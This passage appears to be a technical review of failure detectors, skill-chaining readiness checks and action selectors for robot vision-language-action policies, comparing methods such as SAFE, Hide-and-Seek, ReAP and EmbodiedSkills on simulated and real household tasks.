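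False alarms add up over a chain of skills, even when their rate is capped. Gu and colleagues used α = 15% when they measured how early SAFE raises alarms. If each of ten flawless skills had an independent 15% chance of a false alarm, 80% of flawless breakfast runs would contain at least one. With a 5% chance per skill, 40% would.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the new run comes from a different pool, for example because the task, the lighting or the policy has changed. Gu and colleagues set the thresholds on seen tasks and measured false alarms on unseen ones. In three of their five tests, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit. Park and colleagues say the same-pool condition holds only approximately for unseen tasks.

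### Detectors that use other signals

Some detectors need only successful runs. They learn what normal operation looks like and treat departures from it as warnings. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these. FAIL-Detect compared a range of signals for doing this. The best, LogpZO, is a network that estimates how typical the current scene is of the successful runs. FIPER combines the novelty of the scene with the policy's uncertainty about what to do, which it measures by sampling several action chunks for the same scene and checking how widely they differ.

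Sentinel, from Agia and colleagues, compares each plan with the one before it. Suppose a policy plans 50 actions, executes ten and then plans again. The last 40 actions of the old plan and the first 40 of the new one cover the same moments, and if they differ sharply, the policy may be failing. Sentinel's test for this, called STAC, samples many plans at each planning step (256 in the original experiments) and compares them with the samples from the previous step. But a policy can also repeat a useless movement consistently, so Sentinel also uses a VLM to check the video for progress.

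Drawing that many samples makes a large VLA too slow. VLA-FAIL needs only the plan the policy has already made. It measures how much that plan differs from the previous one and divides by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also measures how far the policy's last-layer vectors are from those computed on its training data. It raises an alarm if either value is too high. The method needs no failure data and adds 1–2% to the time the policy takes to choose each action.

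Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, and scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over the 12 combinations of task and policy, VLA-FAIL scored 0.86, the sampling half of FIPER 0.79 and STAC 0.63. Plan disagreement alone scored 0.89, so adding the vector distance lowered the average, although they found that the distance tends to give earlier warnings. The best signal depends on the policy. On a large set of simulated tasks, STAC was the best of the six detectors for X-VLA and the worst for π0.5.

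Park and colleagues keep SAFE's approach of learning from failed runs but object to its labels. Most of the early moments in a failed run are normal, and labelling them all as failure blurs the difference the detector is supposed to learn. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, has to learn which moments indicate failure without a label for each one. Training requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run, wherever the two occur. It then finds the sharpest jump in the failed run's score and pushes the average after the jump above the average before it. When Park and colleagues labelled every moment instead and kept the rest of the design, accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

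All of these detectors assess only the current scene, but whether it leads to success or failure can depend on the robot's next movement. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a forecast. One network learns from camera images to score the current scene. A second takes the scene and the proposed action chunk, predicts how the first network would represent the scene after those actions, and scores that prediction before the robot moves. Either score can trigger the alarm.

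Liu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the forecast depends on the action. When they trained the forecaster with every action set to zero, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60. When they gave the originally trained forecaster action chunks from other runs of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.67.

### The same detectors on the same runs

Park and colleagues reran several competing methods under the same protocol. The table gives balanced accuracy on seen tasks before the slash and on unseen tasks after it. VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

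| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.71 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.48 |
| LogpZO (from FAIL-Detect) | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| STAC (half of Sentinel) | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Action spread (half of FIPER) | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.59 |

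Hide-and-Seek ranks first in every column, and SAFE-MLP ranks second in most. The comparison puts Sentinel and FIPER at a disadvantage because it includes only one of each method's two signals.

Park and colleagues got different timing results from those in the SAFE paper. They had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video, and four researchers agreed with 91% of its marks in a sample. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the mark on average, by 2% to 8% of the run's length. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the mark, by 27% of the run's length. Park and colleagues attribute the delay to SAFE-MLP's running total, which makes its score highest late in a run regardless of when the failure happened.

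Hide-and-Seek was also compared with an eight-billion-parameter VLM that watched the OpenVLA runs. The VLM scored 0.71 to Hide-and-Seek's 0.84 and took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with Hide-and-Seek's one millisecond. The speed difference is real, but the accuracy comparison is weak because a run counted as failed if the VLM classified any single frame as a failure. A small error rate per frame would therefore add up to many false alarms. Checking after each finished step, as Guardian does, would avoid this problem.

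Liu and colleagues ran FIPER with both of its signals, and it did much better. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its balanced accuracy was 0.81, ahead of ReAP at 0.77 and SAFE-MLP at 0.69. But its alarms came late, which may leave little of the run to rescue. If a missed failure counts as an alarm at the very end, FIPER's average alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for SAFE-MLP and 33% for ReAP.

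On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 for ReAP, 0.75 for SAFE-MLP, 0.73 for LogpZO, 0.69 for FIPER and 0.63 for STAC. Choosing an action took 67 milliseconds with the policy alone, 81 with ReAP's forecaster added, and about 224 with STAC or FIPER added.

These scores are comparable only within one paper. For SAFE-MLP on OpenVLA and LIBERO-10, Liu and colleagues report 0.69, while Park and colleagues, who used other runs and a different range of alarm thresholds, report 0.78 to 0.82. That difference is larger than most of those between neighbouring detectors. Each paper's own detector also scores at or near the top.

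### Failures that look familiar

The main objection to all of these detectors is that a failure can look like normal operation. If the breakfast robot misses the handle but continues to the sink as usual, its successive plans agree and its vectors resemble those of a normal carry. Seligmann and colleagues concede that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both vectors and actions are consistent, such as when a policy stops confidently or does not follow its instruction.

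SAFE may be able to detect failures in which the policy keeps moving calmly, because it learns from failed runs. If the policy's internal vectors differ even slightly when the gripper is empty, training can pick up the difference. Gu and colleagues show two such failures, one by OpenVLA and one by π0, in which the policy missed the grasp but went on to the placing movement. SAFE-LSTM raised the alarm in both, although neither task was in its training. But these are chosen examples, and none of the papers reports separately how many calm failures its detector missed.

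The results on unseen tasks are the best available test of whether SAFE learned to recognise failure in general. If it did, its accuracy should carry over to any new task, and in simulation most of it does. But many of the simulated failures had symptoms that look much the same in every task, so SAFE could be detecting those symptoms instead. π0-FAST's arm typically made unstable movements and ended up out of the camera's view, while OpenVLA froze or shook. The simulated tasks were also new only to the detector, because the policies had trained on LIBERO.

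On the Franka arm, the tasks were more varied and nobody had tuned the policy to them. Plots of the vectors no longer showed a clear failure zone, and SAFE-MLP's score fell from 0.87 to 0.64. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures in such different tasks have no common meaning for the detector to learn. This fits the objection. Across tasks, the detector seems to recognize mostly general signs that a policy is struggling, and is much less able to tell that a particular task has gone wrong.

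Park and colleagues have a more encouraging result from a real arm. Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on both seen and unseen kitchen tasks, and on cube tasks it fell only from 0.97 on seen tasks to 0.91 on unseen ones. But the unseen tasks were always close to the seen ones. For example, a detector trained on runs with a toy duck and a bowl might be tested on a carrot and the same bowl. The team had also tuned the policy on all of the tasks. For the breakfast robot, an internal alarm would probably detect an arm that freezes or jerks in front of a new kind of cup, but it would probably miss a smooth pickup of the wrong mug.

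## Chained household skills in BEHAVIOR-1K: competent alone, unreliable in sequence

Guardian and SAFE evaluate one behaviour at a time. A household task is a chain of behaviours, each starting from wherever the last one left the robot. Suppose the breakfast robot drives to the table and stops with the mug in plain view but 20 centimetres out of reach. The drive looks like a success, but the pickup will fail however good the grasping policy is.

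Rui, Zuo and colleagues call this a *semantic handoff* failure in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, their July 2026 study of ten household tasks. The tasks come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday activities in a physics simulator, and each counts as solved only when every condition in its goal holds. A planner splits each task into skills, which VLAs carry out one after another. The robot solved almost none of the tasks, and the researchers tried to find out which component was responsible.

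### The skill contract

Every time the planner calls a skill, it fills in six fields. Together they form a contract between the planner and the policy. For a drive to a radio, the contract looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `move_to`, one of nine skills |
| Arguments | the radio |
| Prompt | "navigate to the radio", the instruction for the VLA |
| Budget | 800 simulator steps |
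| Check interval | 200 simulator steps |
| Postcondition | the radio appears close up in the head camera, within arm's reach |

Each skill has a step budget because a VLA has no reliable stop signal, and the budgets vary because some skills take longer than others. In the human demonstrations, putting something into a container took 11.5 seconds on average, while opening a door took 31.4 seconds. Opening a door therefore gets 1,500 steps, or about 50 seconds.

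Every 200 steps, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives images from the head camera and both wrist cameras, along with the postcondition. If it outputs yes with a confidence above 0.6, the skill ends and the planner advances to the next one. Otherwise the skill keeps running until its budget runs out or the planner changes the plan. After a failure, the planner can retry the skill or replan, and it usually has the robot drive up to the object again before another attempt. The whole run may last twice as long as the human demonstration.

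In the radio task, the first check came back negative, with a confidence of 0.8, because the head camera showed no radio close up. The answer included a hint to search for the radio. The robot drove again, got within reach of the radio and eventually switched it on.

The policies behind the nine skills are versions of π0.5. Rui and colleagues trained it on demonstration segments from all the skills, then made six specialists, including one for grasping and one for doors.

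### Done, but not ready

A verifier that checks only the postcondition tests whether the current skill has finished, not whether the next one can start. For example, a robot may open a cupboard door and satisfy "the door is open", but end up where it can't see the next object.

Roboticists knew of the problem before VLAs existed. In *Habitat 2.0*, Szot, Clegg and colleagues (2021) trained separate household skills in simulation and found that one skill often didn't set up the next to succeed. The robot drove to a bad spot for the next grasp, opened a drawer only partway, or knocked away an object it needed later.

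Learned skills are especially vulnerable because their training segments begin where a human demonstrator had just finished the previous step well. In a real chain, the gripper may be at an odd angle, or an object may have shifted. Such states can be legitimate endings for the previous skill and still lie outside the next skill's training data, which creates a distribution shift between the two policies.

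Rui and colleagues propose adding a readiness test, so that a skill ends only if both its postcondition and the next skill's starting requirements hold. Each type of skill would have a template. Before a pickup, the object must be visible and graspable. Before opening a door, the handle must be visible and within reach. Before placing something in a container, the robot must be holding it, and the container must be reachable with its opening plausibly accessible. They didn't evaluate this test. Their system has only a rough substitute, the arm's-reach requirement in the postcondition of every `move_to`.

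The proposal brings back preconditions like those Shakey's programmers wrote down, but uses a VLM to check them from images. It checks only the next skill's preconditions, whereas PLANEX checked what all the remaining steps needed. If the robot knocks a spoon off the table while picking up the mug, the test for "place the mug" will still pass, and the problem will not show up until several skills later.

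Another option is to change the skills. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) trains each skill to start from the states where the previous skill actually ends, and to keep its own end states narrow enough for the next skill. Without that limit on end states, each skill would have to handle a wider range of starting states than the one before. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) lets the robot drive while picking up or placing an object, so starting from a poor position matters less.

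### How much of the loss is multiplication?

To test each skill on its own, Rui and colleagues restored the simulator to the moment in a demonstration where the skill begins and ran only that skill. They used Gemini to evaluate the outcome, and people reviewed its evaluations.

| Skill | Successes from a clean start |
|---|---|
| Move to | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in | 11 of 13 |
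| Place on | 6 of 6 |
| Open door | 7 of 7 |
| Close door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on switch | 7 of 8 |

They then ran the same policies in sequence, three times per task. For each run, a person watched the video and counted how many steps of a reference plan the robot had completed. On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps. The average was 50% for turning on the radio, 46% for making microwave popcorn and zero for hiding Easter eggs. In the round that the study reports in detail, with one run per task, the robot solved only the radio task.

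Some of this loss would occur in any long chain. In a 12-step task, the robot might move, pick something up, move again and put it in a container, three times over. At the rates in the table, a step succeeds about 83% of the time, so all 12 succeed only 11% of the time. If the run stops at its first failure, the robot completes 37% of the plan on average. The three tasks with 12-step plans reached 22%, 8% and 0%.

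The true gap is probably larger, because the 37% figure was calculated without retries, and this robot could retry. With a perfect verifier and one retry per step, the same rates would give 81%.

The isolated rates are uncertain, though. With 27 successes in 35 tries, the real rate for moving could plausibly be as low as 61%. Expected progress would then be 22% without retries, equal to the best of the three observed values, and 57% with one retry. The rates also pool all ten tasks. The 29 pickups average about three per task, too few to show that the robot can pick up an Easter egg even from a clean start. So multiplying the isolated rates probably doesn't explain the whole loss, but handoffs may not account for all of the rest.

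Individual attempts show the same pattern. In the logs of the detailed round, 100 of 232 attempts succeeded (43%), compared with 90 of 104 (87%) from clean starts. The comparison is somewhat biased against the chained runs because a robot stuck on one skill keeps adding failures for that skill.

### From "reached the area" to "within arm's reach"

In one experiment, Rui and colleagues did change the handoff itself. They ran the ten tasks twice with the same policies and starting scenes. One run used a lenient check on driving, which passed when the robot had reached the target's area, and the other used the arm's-reach check.

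| | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Attempts to move | 74 | 99 |
| Failures of readiness | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find the target | 31 | 37 |
| Failures of control | 61 | 58 |
| All failed attempts | 115 | 130 |

One extra solved task in ten could be luck, but the check seems to have helped, since in the logs the radio's switch worked only after the check had sent the robot closer. Readiness failures rose largely because the stricter check fails drives that the lenient one would have passed.

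Control failures fell only from 61 to 58 once the check required the robot to be within arm's reach. If the robot had been missing grasps mainly because it stood too far away, we would expect a larger drop. The VLM may judge distance poorly from pictures, or the robot may have attempted more grasps because it got further in the task.

Being within reach may not be enough either. Chai, Lee and Lim (2025), in *N2M*, tested this for closing a drawer in a simulated kitchen. Two policies succeeded 93% and 97% of the time when they started from the position used to collect the training demonstrations, but 16% and 15% of the time when they started from positions that guaranteed only physical reach. The arm could reach the drawer in both cases, but from an unfamiliar angle the camera images were unlike the training images.

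For N2M, engineers run the policy from various positions and record the ones that work, then train a network to predict good starting positions from the robot's depth camera. For the drawer, this raised success to 55% and 56%. For moving an apple from a counter to a cabinet, 20 successful runs were enough for N2M to beat the demonstration position, so that position isn't always the best place for the policy to start. People who chose positions by intuition struggled at first but improved as they watched the policy succeed and fail.

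A learned readiness test could use the same information. *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a network that uses the current view to predict how likely a fixed policy is to succeed from each nearby position. This prediction is closer to a learned skill's real precondition than "within arm's reach" is, but it requires trials with each policy, and new trials when the policy changes.

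### What 130 failed attempts had in common

Rui and colleagues sorted the failures in the arm's-reach runs by cause, using the reasons included with the verifier's verdicts. They left out two attempts in which the verifier was at fault.

| Cause | Failed attempts | Typical case | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | 31 grasps that didn't close or hold, 15 handles or switches that didn't move, 12 misplaced objects | demonstrations rich in contact |
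| Grounding | 37 | the target is out of view, or the robot goes to the wrong one of several | training on which object is meant |
| Readiness | 35 | the robot stops short of arm's reach | training from the end states of earlier skills |

A success rate alone couldn't guide this work, since better grasp data wouldn't help a robot that is looking at the wrong door. But the categories describe where a failure appeared, which may not be where it began. If the robot parks at a bad angle and then misses the object with its gripper, the attempt counts as a control failure even though the parking caused it. The table also counts attempts, not runs, so a grasp that fails five times in a row weighs five times as much as one that fails once and ends the run.

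In most of the cases in the readiness row, the verifier correctly rejected the robot's position, and the driving policy used up its budget without reaching a good one. A better readiness test wouldn't have helped in those cases. The policy has to learn to get the robot into position from an untidy start.

### Nobody audited the passes

The sorting depends on the verifier. In the audit described earlier, 20 of 21 failure verdicts were judged correct. But the auditors, two of the study's authors, saw only the same camera images as the verifier, so they would have missed anything hidden from all three cameras. The study does not report how many of the verifier's pass verdicts were correct.

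The passes in the log seem to need an audit. For "Bring in wood", the log has 15 successes in 16 attempts, but the person who scored the videos gave the task an average of 10.3% over three runs. The reference plan has 13 steps, so the mean and spread correspond to one, one and two completed steps. For "Hide Easter eggs", the log has nine successes, but the person credited no completed steps in any of the three runs. The scores for all ten tasks imply that the person credited at most 23 steps in any one round, while the log of the detailed round has 100 successes.

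False accepts would produce this pattern. The rule for advancing makes them more likely, because a single confident yes ends the skill. A budget of 800 steps allows four checks. If each check has a 20% chance of passing a failure, and the errors are independent, a failing attempt passes at least one check 59% of the time. In practice, the errors would probably repeat because the pictures change little between checks, which would make the figure lower.

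Repeated moves are a more innocent explanation, but they can't account for all the extra successes. If the robot drives to the woodpile five times, the log can count five successes, but the reference plan credits only one. Of the 99 attempts to move, 35 failed on readiness, so at most 64 of the 100 successes were moves. That leaves at least 36 other successes, which still exceeds the 23 credited steps, although some may be repeated pickups of an object that the robot kept dropping.

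The robot may also have made real progress by a route that isn't in the reference plan, and the scorer gave no credit for it. The log covers one round and the progress scores cover three, but this difference explains little because none of the wood runs got beyond two steps.

The log also lists only ten verifier calls for the 16 wood attempts, so at least five of the 15 successes had no verdict of their own. Over all ten tasks it lists 196 calls in 137,823 simulator steps, but a check every 200 steps would have produced nearly 700. The study doesn't explain the difference, and some of the "successes" may not be the VLM's judgments.

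The simulator tracks the position of every piece of wood, so checking the 15 recorded successes against that data would show whether they were real. Until someone does this, the breakdown of failures by cause is incomplete. The wood run made almost no progress but adds only one failure to the count, because failures that the system records as successes are never assigned a cause.

### One cause for each failed run

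In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues avoided this gap by having people decide what went wrong. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, they used 20 tasks that require the robot to move between work areas. Their VLA succeeded in 80% of tests on single skills. When a planner called the VLA for one skill after another, the robot completed 19 of 100 runs.

They also calculated the success rate expected from chain length alone. The tasks have between 2 and 15 subtasks, and if each subtask succeeded independently 80% of the time, the average task would succeed 41% of the time. Chain length therefore accounts for the drop from 80% to 41%, and something else for the drop from 41% to 19%. The planner could also repeat a failed subtask. With a perfect verifier, one retry per failed subtask would raise the 41% to 84%, so here too the comparison without retries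 understates the shortfall.

For each of the 81 failed runs, an OpenAI coding model suggested a point of failure three times. Human reviewers then checked the suggestions against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of where things were. They chose the earliest uncorrected error that prevented the robot from completing the task. If the robot parked badly, stayed there and missed three grasps, the run counted once, as a positioning failure.

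By this method, 17 runs failed because of planning errors, 21 because of navigation or positioning errors, and 43 because of manipulation errors. Three reviewers independently labelled 30 of the runs, and all three agreed on 26. The categories don't match those of Rui and colleagues exactly, but in both studies the largest group was runs in which the robot reached the right place and then failed at manipulation.

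Wang, Li and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by repairing one stage at a time without changing the VLA. Success rose from 19% to 25% when they gave the planner a worked example from a demonstration video, to 29% when they added a searchable memory of earlier camera pictures, to 40% when they added a way to correct the robot's position, and to 47% when they added a way to correct the gripper's. Correcting the robot's position produced the largest gain, and the only single gain too large to put down to chance.

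The position correction begins with a readiness check. The software finds the target in the camera image and measures its distance with the depth camera. A target up to 75 centimetres away counts as reachable. If it is between 75 centimetres and a metre away, the robot shifts its base by at most 25 centimetres, and beyond a metre it plans a new place to stand. The thresholds come from successful training runs. The check uses only distance and doesn't account for whether the arm can bend to reach the target or would hit something.

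The check is crude, but when Wang, Li and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else, success fell from 47% to 36% on the same 100 starting scenes. This is much stronger evidence for readiness checks than one extra radio in ten. It's also evidence for this particular kind of check, which measures distance with a sensor, whereas Rui and colleagues had a VLM estimate it from pictures.

The position correction rescued 15 runs. Reviewers had attributed 11 of those failures to navigation or positioning and four to manipulation. Poor positioning may also have caused those four failures, or the correction may have helped a later step in some other way.

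| Outcome of 100 runs | Planner and VLA | With all four repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 19 | 47 |
| Planning failure | 17 | 1 |
| Navigation or positioning failure | 21 | 5 |
| Manipulation failure | 43 | 47 |

Manipulation failures rose slightly because 12 runs that used to fail earlier now reached manipulation and failed there. Of the 43 runs that originally failed at manipulation, 34 still did after all four repairs. The robot now dropped objects on the way, put them in the wrong place or knocked over the scene, which a better starting position doesn't prevent.

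Success rates also rose in other settings. On new kitchen scenes, they went from 18% to 49%. On five BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, with policies retrained for that benchmark, they went from 14% to 37%. A real two-armed robot tasked with carrying a storage box and serving a meal succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, up from 5.

Still, a stronger policy did nearly as well with no planner, readiness check or repairs. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a VLA that Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movement, scored 44% and 45% on the two sets of kitchen scenes. The researchers didn't add the repairs to that policy, so it's unclear how much they would still help.

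### One policy for the whole task

The leading BEHAVIOR entries of 2025 didn't split the work among separately trained skills as Rui and colleagues did. The benchmark's annual challenge scores each run by the fraction of goal conditions it meets. Because this fraction counts goal conditions rather than steps of a plan, it isn't comparable with the 19.5% above. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes that year's second-place entry, the two best entries of 2025 averaged 0.260 and 0.251.

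Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, built on the 2025 winner and came ninth in 2026, scoring 0.392. Their single VLA learns all 100 tasks from complete demonstrations and predicts which stage of the task it is in. Each stage still has to leave the robot in a position to start the next, but the VLA was trained on demonstrations that include those transitions.

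For 14 tasks on which this policy was weak, they handed control to GPT-6 Astra, which used the camera images and moved the robot with software tools. The average score on those tasks rose from 0.108 to 0.639. The public submission, which included only part of these results, scored 0.446 and fully completed 27.3% of its runs.

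## EmbodiedSkills: comparing predicted consequences before acting

Guardian and SAFE evaluate a step only after the robot has begun it. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that forecasts the results of several possible movements, compares them before the robot acts, and executes only the most promising one. The system does this without changing the policy.

For each decision, the system observes the scene and the policy proposes five actions. Three separately trained models predict what each action would do. The system selects one action based on these predictions, and the robot executes it. An action can be a chunk of arm movements or a single pick-and-place command.

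The three predictors are world action models, which connect actions to the scenes that follow. In the pick-and-place tests, a vision network called V-JEPA 2 turns the camera image into 1,024 numbers, and a fixed random projection compresses these to 32. The predictors forecast these 32 numbers rather than future images, and score how likely the action is to lead to success.

### One decision with invented scores

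Suppose the policy proposes five ways to grasp the breakfast mug. The scores in this table are invented. Each score is one predictor's estimate of the chance that the task will succeed with that grasp, and the spread is the standard deviation of a grasp's three estimates.

| Grasp | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Mean | Spread | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near rim (first choice) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
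| Handle | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Base | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Far rim | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The handle grasp has the highest mean score, but the third predictor's score differs sharply from the other two. Subtracting the spread moves the handle grasp from first place to fourth. The body grasp then ranks first because all three predictors score it somewhat higher than the policy's first choice.

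The first choice is the reference because the robot would have executed it without a selector, so an alternative is worth taking only if it is better. A small comparison network gives a second estimate of whether switching would help, based on how well the predicted effects agree.

A fixed reference also makes it possible to count how often the selector helps or hurts. A rescue is a run that fails with the first choice but succeeds with the selected action, and a harm is the reverse. On CLIPort, a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, selecting by the mean of the three predictors replaced the first choice in 1,506 of 1,800 trials, with 103 rescues and 71 harms. Subtracting the predictors' spread from the mean reduced this to 986 replacements, with 87 rescues and 37 harms, so the penalty lost 16 rescues but avoided 34 harms. The comparison network added only two successes.

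### Learning from branches

An ordinary log of robot runs is poor training data for such a selector because it contains only one action per situation. A predictor can score well on it by learning which situations are easy. But when the selector chooses, the five actions all start from the same situation, so only the differences between them matter.

Wang and colleagues therefore train on branches. They save a state in the simulator, execute one of the proposed actions, and let the policy continue to the end, then restore the state and repeat with the next action. Each branch supplies two labels, the scene just after the action, from which the predictor learns what the action did, and whether the run succeeded. For CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out five instructions in a row, the training set had branches from 194 starting states and the validation set from 69.

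*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without this kind of training. It studies Cosmos Policy, a model that proposes actions, predicts the resulting scene and estimates its value. After further training on 1,200 ordinary runs, the model's value estimates separated promising situations from hopeless ones well, scoring 0.90 where chance is 0.5. But using them to choose among actions in the same situation achieved almost none of the possible gain.

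Branching requires a simulator, because nobody can return a real kitchen exactly to its state before a grasp. Even in simulation, Gao and colleagues had to save the state of the random-number generator and of the stove flames, as well as the positions of the objects, to make their branches repeatable.

### Results on three benchmarks

All three tests ran in simulation and compared the selector with the policy's first choice.

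| Benchmark | Trials | Successes with first choice | Successes with selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld MT50 (50 tasks for one arm) | 2,500 | 1,907 (76.28%) | 1,966 (78.64%) |
| CLIPort (18 task settings) | 1,800 | 611 (33.94%) | 663 (36.83%) |
| CALVIN (chains of five tasks) | 1,000 | 771 (77.10%) | 779 (77.90%) |

The CLIPort result is the best supported. Switching rescued 92 trials and harmed 40, a split that would be very unlikely if switching made no difference on average. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The MetaWorld gain is 59 runs in 2,500. If the two sets of runs were independent, its 95% interval would be about 0 to 4.7 points, so the true improvement could be very small.

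The gain on CALVIN is eight chains in 1,000. Two independent sets of 1,000 runs would often differ by more than that, although here both systems share the first part of every chain, which reduces random variation in the difference between them. The selector also had only one chance to intervene in each chain, at a point fixed in advance, so the CALVIN result is little evidence of how well a selector would work if it could intervene throughout a task.

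The CLIPort gain came mostly from tasks with familiar objects or colours. Eight of its task types have two settings, one with objects or colours seen in training and one with new ones. In the published breakdown, which is for the version without the comparison network, successes rose by 32 in the 800 familiar trials and by 7 in the 800 unfamiliar ones. On the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, success rose from 71% to 84% with familiar colours and fell from 24% to 18% with new ones.

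The gain also depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues tested eight variants, each with one detail changed, such as halving or doubling the size of the predictor network. The original settings produced 50 more successes than the first choice, while the variants produced between 2 fewer and 30 more, with an average of about 15 more. The original settings beat every variant by at least 20 successes, so part of their lead may be luck on these particular trials. The gain on another robot would probably be smaller at first.

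### How much there is to choose from

A selector can't help when all five proposals are bad or when all five would work. On CLIPort's block pyramid with new colours, the robot failed all 100 trials whether it used the first choice or any selector tested. Of the full system's 978 replacements on CLIPort, only 132 changed the outcome.

A perfect selector would succeed whenever at least one of the five proposals does. The paper doesn't report how often that happens, but its ablations imply a minimum. One predictor working alone rescued 104 runs (and harmed 68), so at least 715 of the 1,800 trials, or 39.7%, had a proposal that succeeded. The full system's net gain of 52 runs is at most half of what perfect selection would have added.

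*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured such a ceiling directly for Cosmos Policy, using 48 decision states from four simulated kitchen tasks and trying 16 sampled actions from each. Choosing at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing the action with the best outcome 79.2%. The choice affected success in only six states. In the other 42, the actions either all led to success or all led to failure.

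Another experiment tested whether existing scores could find the better action. Across 24 tasks, with four candidate actions per decision, the policy alone succeeded 65.9% of the time. The best of 17 scoring rules reached 66.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the rules had a VLM rate the predicted image, and one of these gave all four candidates the same rating in 79% of decisions. A general-purpose VLM may be able to tell a dropped mug from a held one but unable to distinguish four almost identical predicted images.

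Gao and colleagues argue that even the ceiling is too high, because it includes gains that come from luck rather than from choosing better actions. Suppose five grasps are equally good and each leads to success 70% of the time. If the robot tries each once and the outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds in 99.8% of cases (1 − 0.3^5). The apparent gain from choosing is almost 30 points, but no selector could obtain any of it, because no grasp is better than the others.

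To remove the effect of luck, they continued each candidate several times from the same state, chose the best candidate using all but one of the continuations, and scored it on the one left out. On three kitchen tasks, the gain was 10.2 points with the ordinary method and 0.9 with this one. More continuations make the selection more accurate, so they repeated the test on another benchmark with 17 per candidate. For three world action models, the share of the apparent gain that a selector could actually obtain was between 24% and 66%. The same caution applies to the 39.7% derived above, insofar as chance affects what happens after the choice.

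Choosing among a policy's samples gains so little because the samples barely differ. In the kitchen tests, they led to gripper positions that were typically 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres apart. Gao and colleagues therefore made their own alternatives by shifting the policy's planned movement several centimetres in various directions. The best of these would have beaten the original plan by 4.5 to 16 points, even after correcting for luck.

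Their selector uses the shifted movements only when a separate predictor predicts that the original plan will fail. In full runs, it raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks left out of its training. This is a larger gain than any of the three in EmbodiedSkills, though on a different policy and different tasks. It suggests that generating better proposals may help more than getting better at choosing among near-identical ones.

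### When the predictors share an error

The spread penalty works only if the predictors disagree when they are wrong. The three EmbodiedSkills predictors started from different random values, but they have the same design and use the same vision network. If that network hardly registers a glass mug, all three may make the same error, and the spread will be small.

The ablations show how much the selector depends on the shared parts. It gained 50 successes on CLIPort with the standard vision network, but only 6 with DINOv2, another vision network. Without the instruction, there were 59 rescues and 59 harms. Without the predicted effects, there were 57 rescues and 59 harms, so the predictions contribute something that the action and the current scene alone did not provide.

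Adding more predictors of the same type helps less. All three together reached 661 successes, compared with 657 for the best pair, although the other two pairs did noticeably worse. Predictors with different vision networks or training data might differ in more useful ways, but averaging their predictions cannot restore information that none of them received.

### Pre-VLA: rejecting instead of comparing

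*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also checks actions before execution, but evaluates each proposal separately. The policy proposes a chunk of five actions, and a verifier estimates the probability that the chunk is sound. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise the policy samples another, up to five in all. The policy needed only 1.3 to 2.0 samples per decision on average, whereas EmbodiedSkills always compares five.

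Judging each action separately requires a well-calibrated score, since the verifier has nothing to compare the action with. When Sun and colleagues applied a threshold to the raw scores, they rejected 33% of good chunks. After they adjusted training for the rarity of bad chunks and calibrated the threshold, the false-reject rate fell to 4.9% and the false-accept rate to 2.0%.

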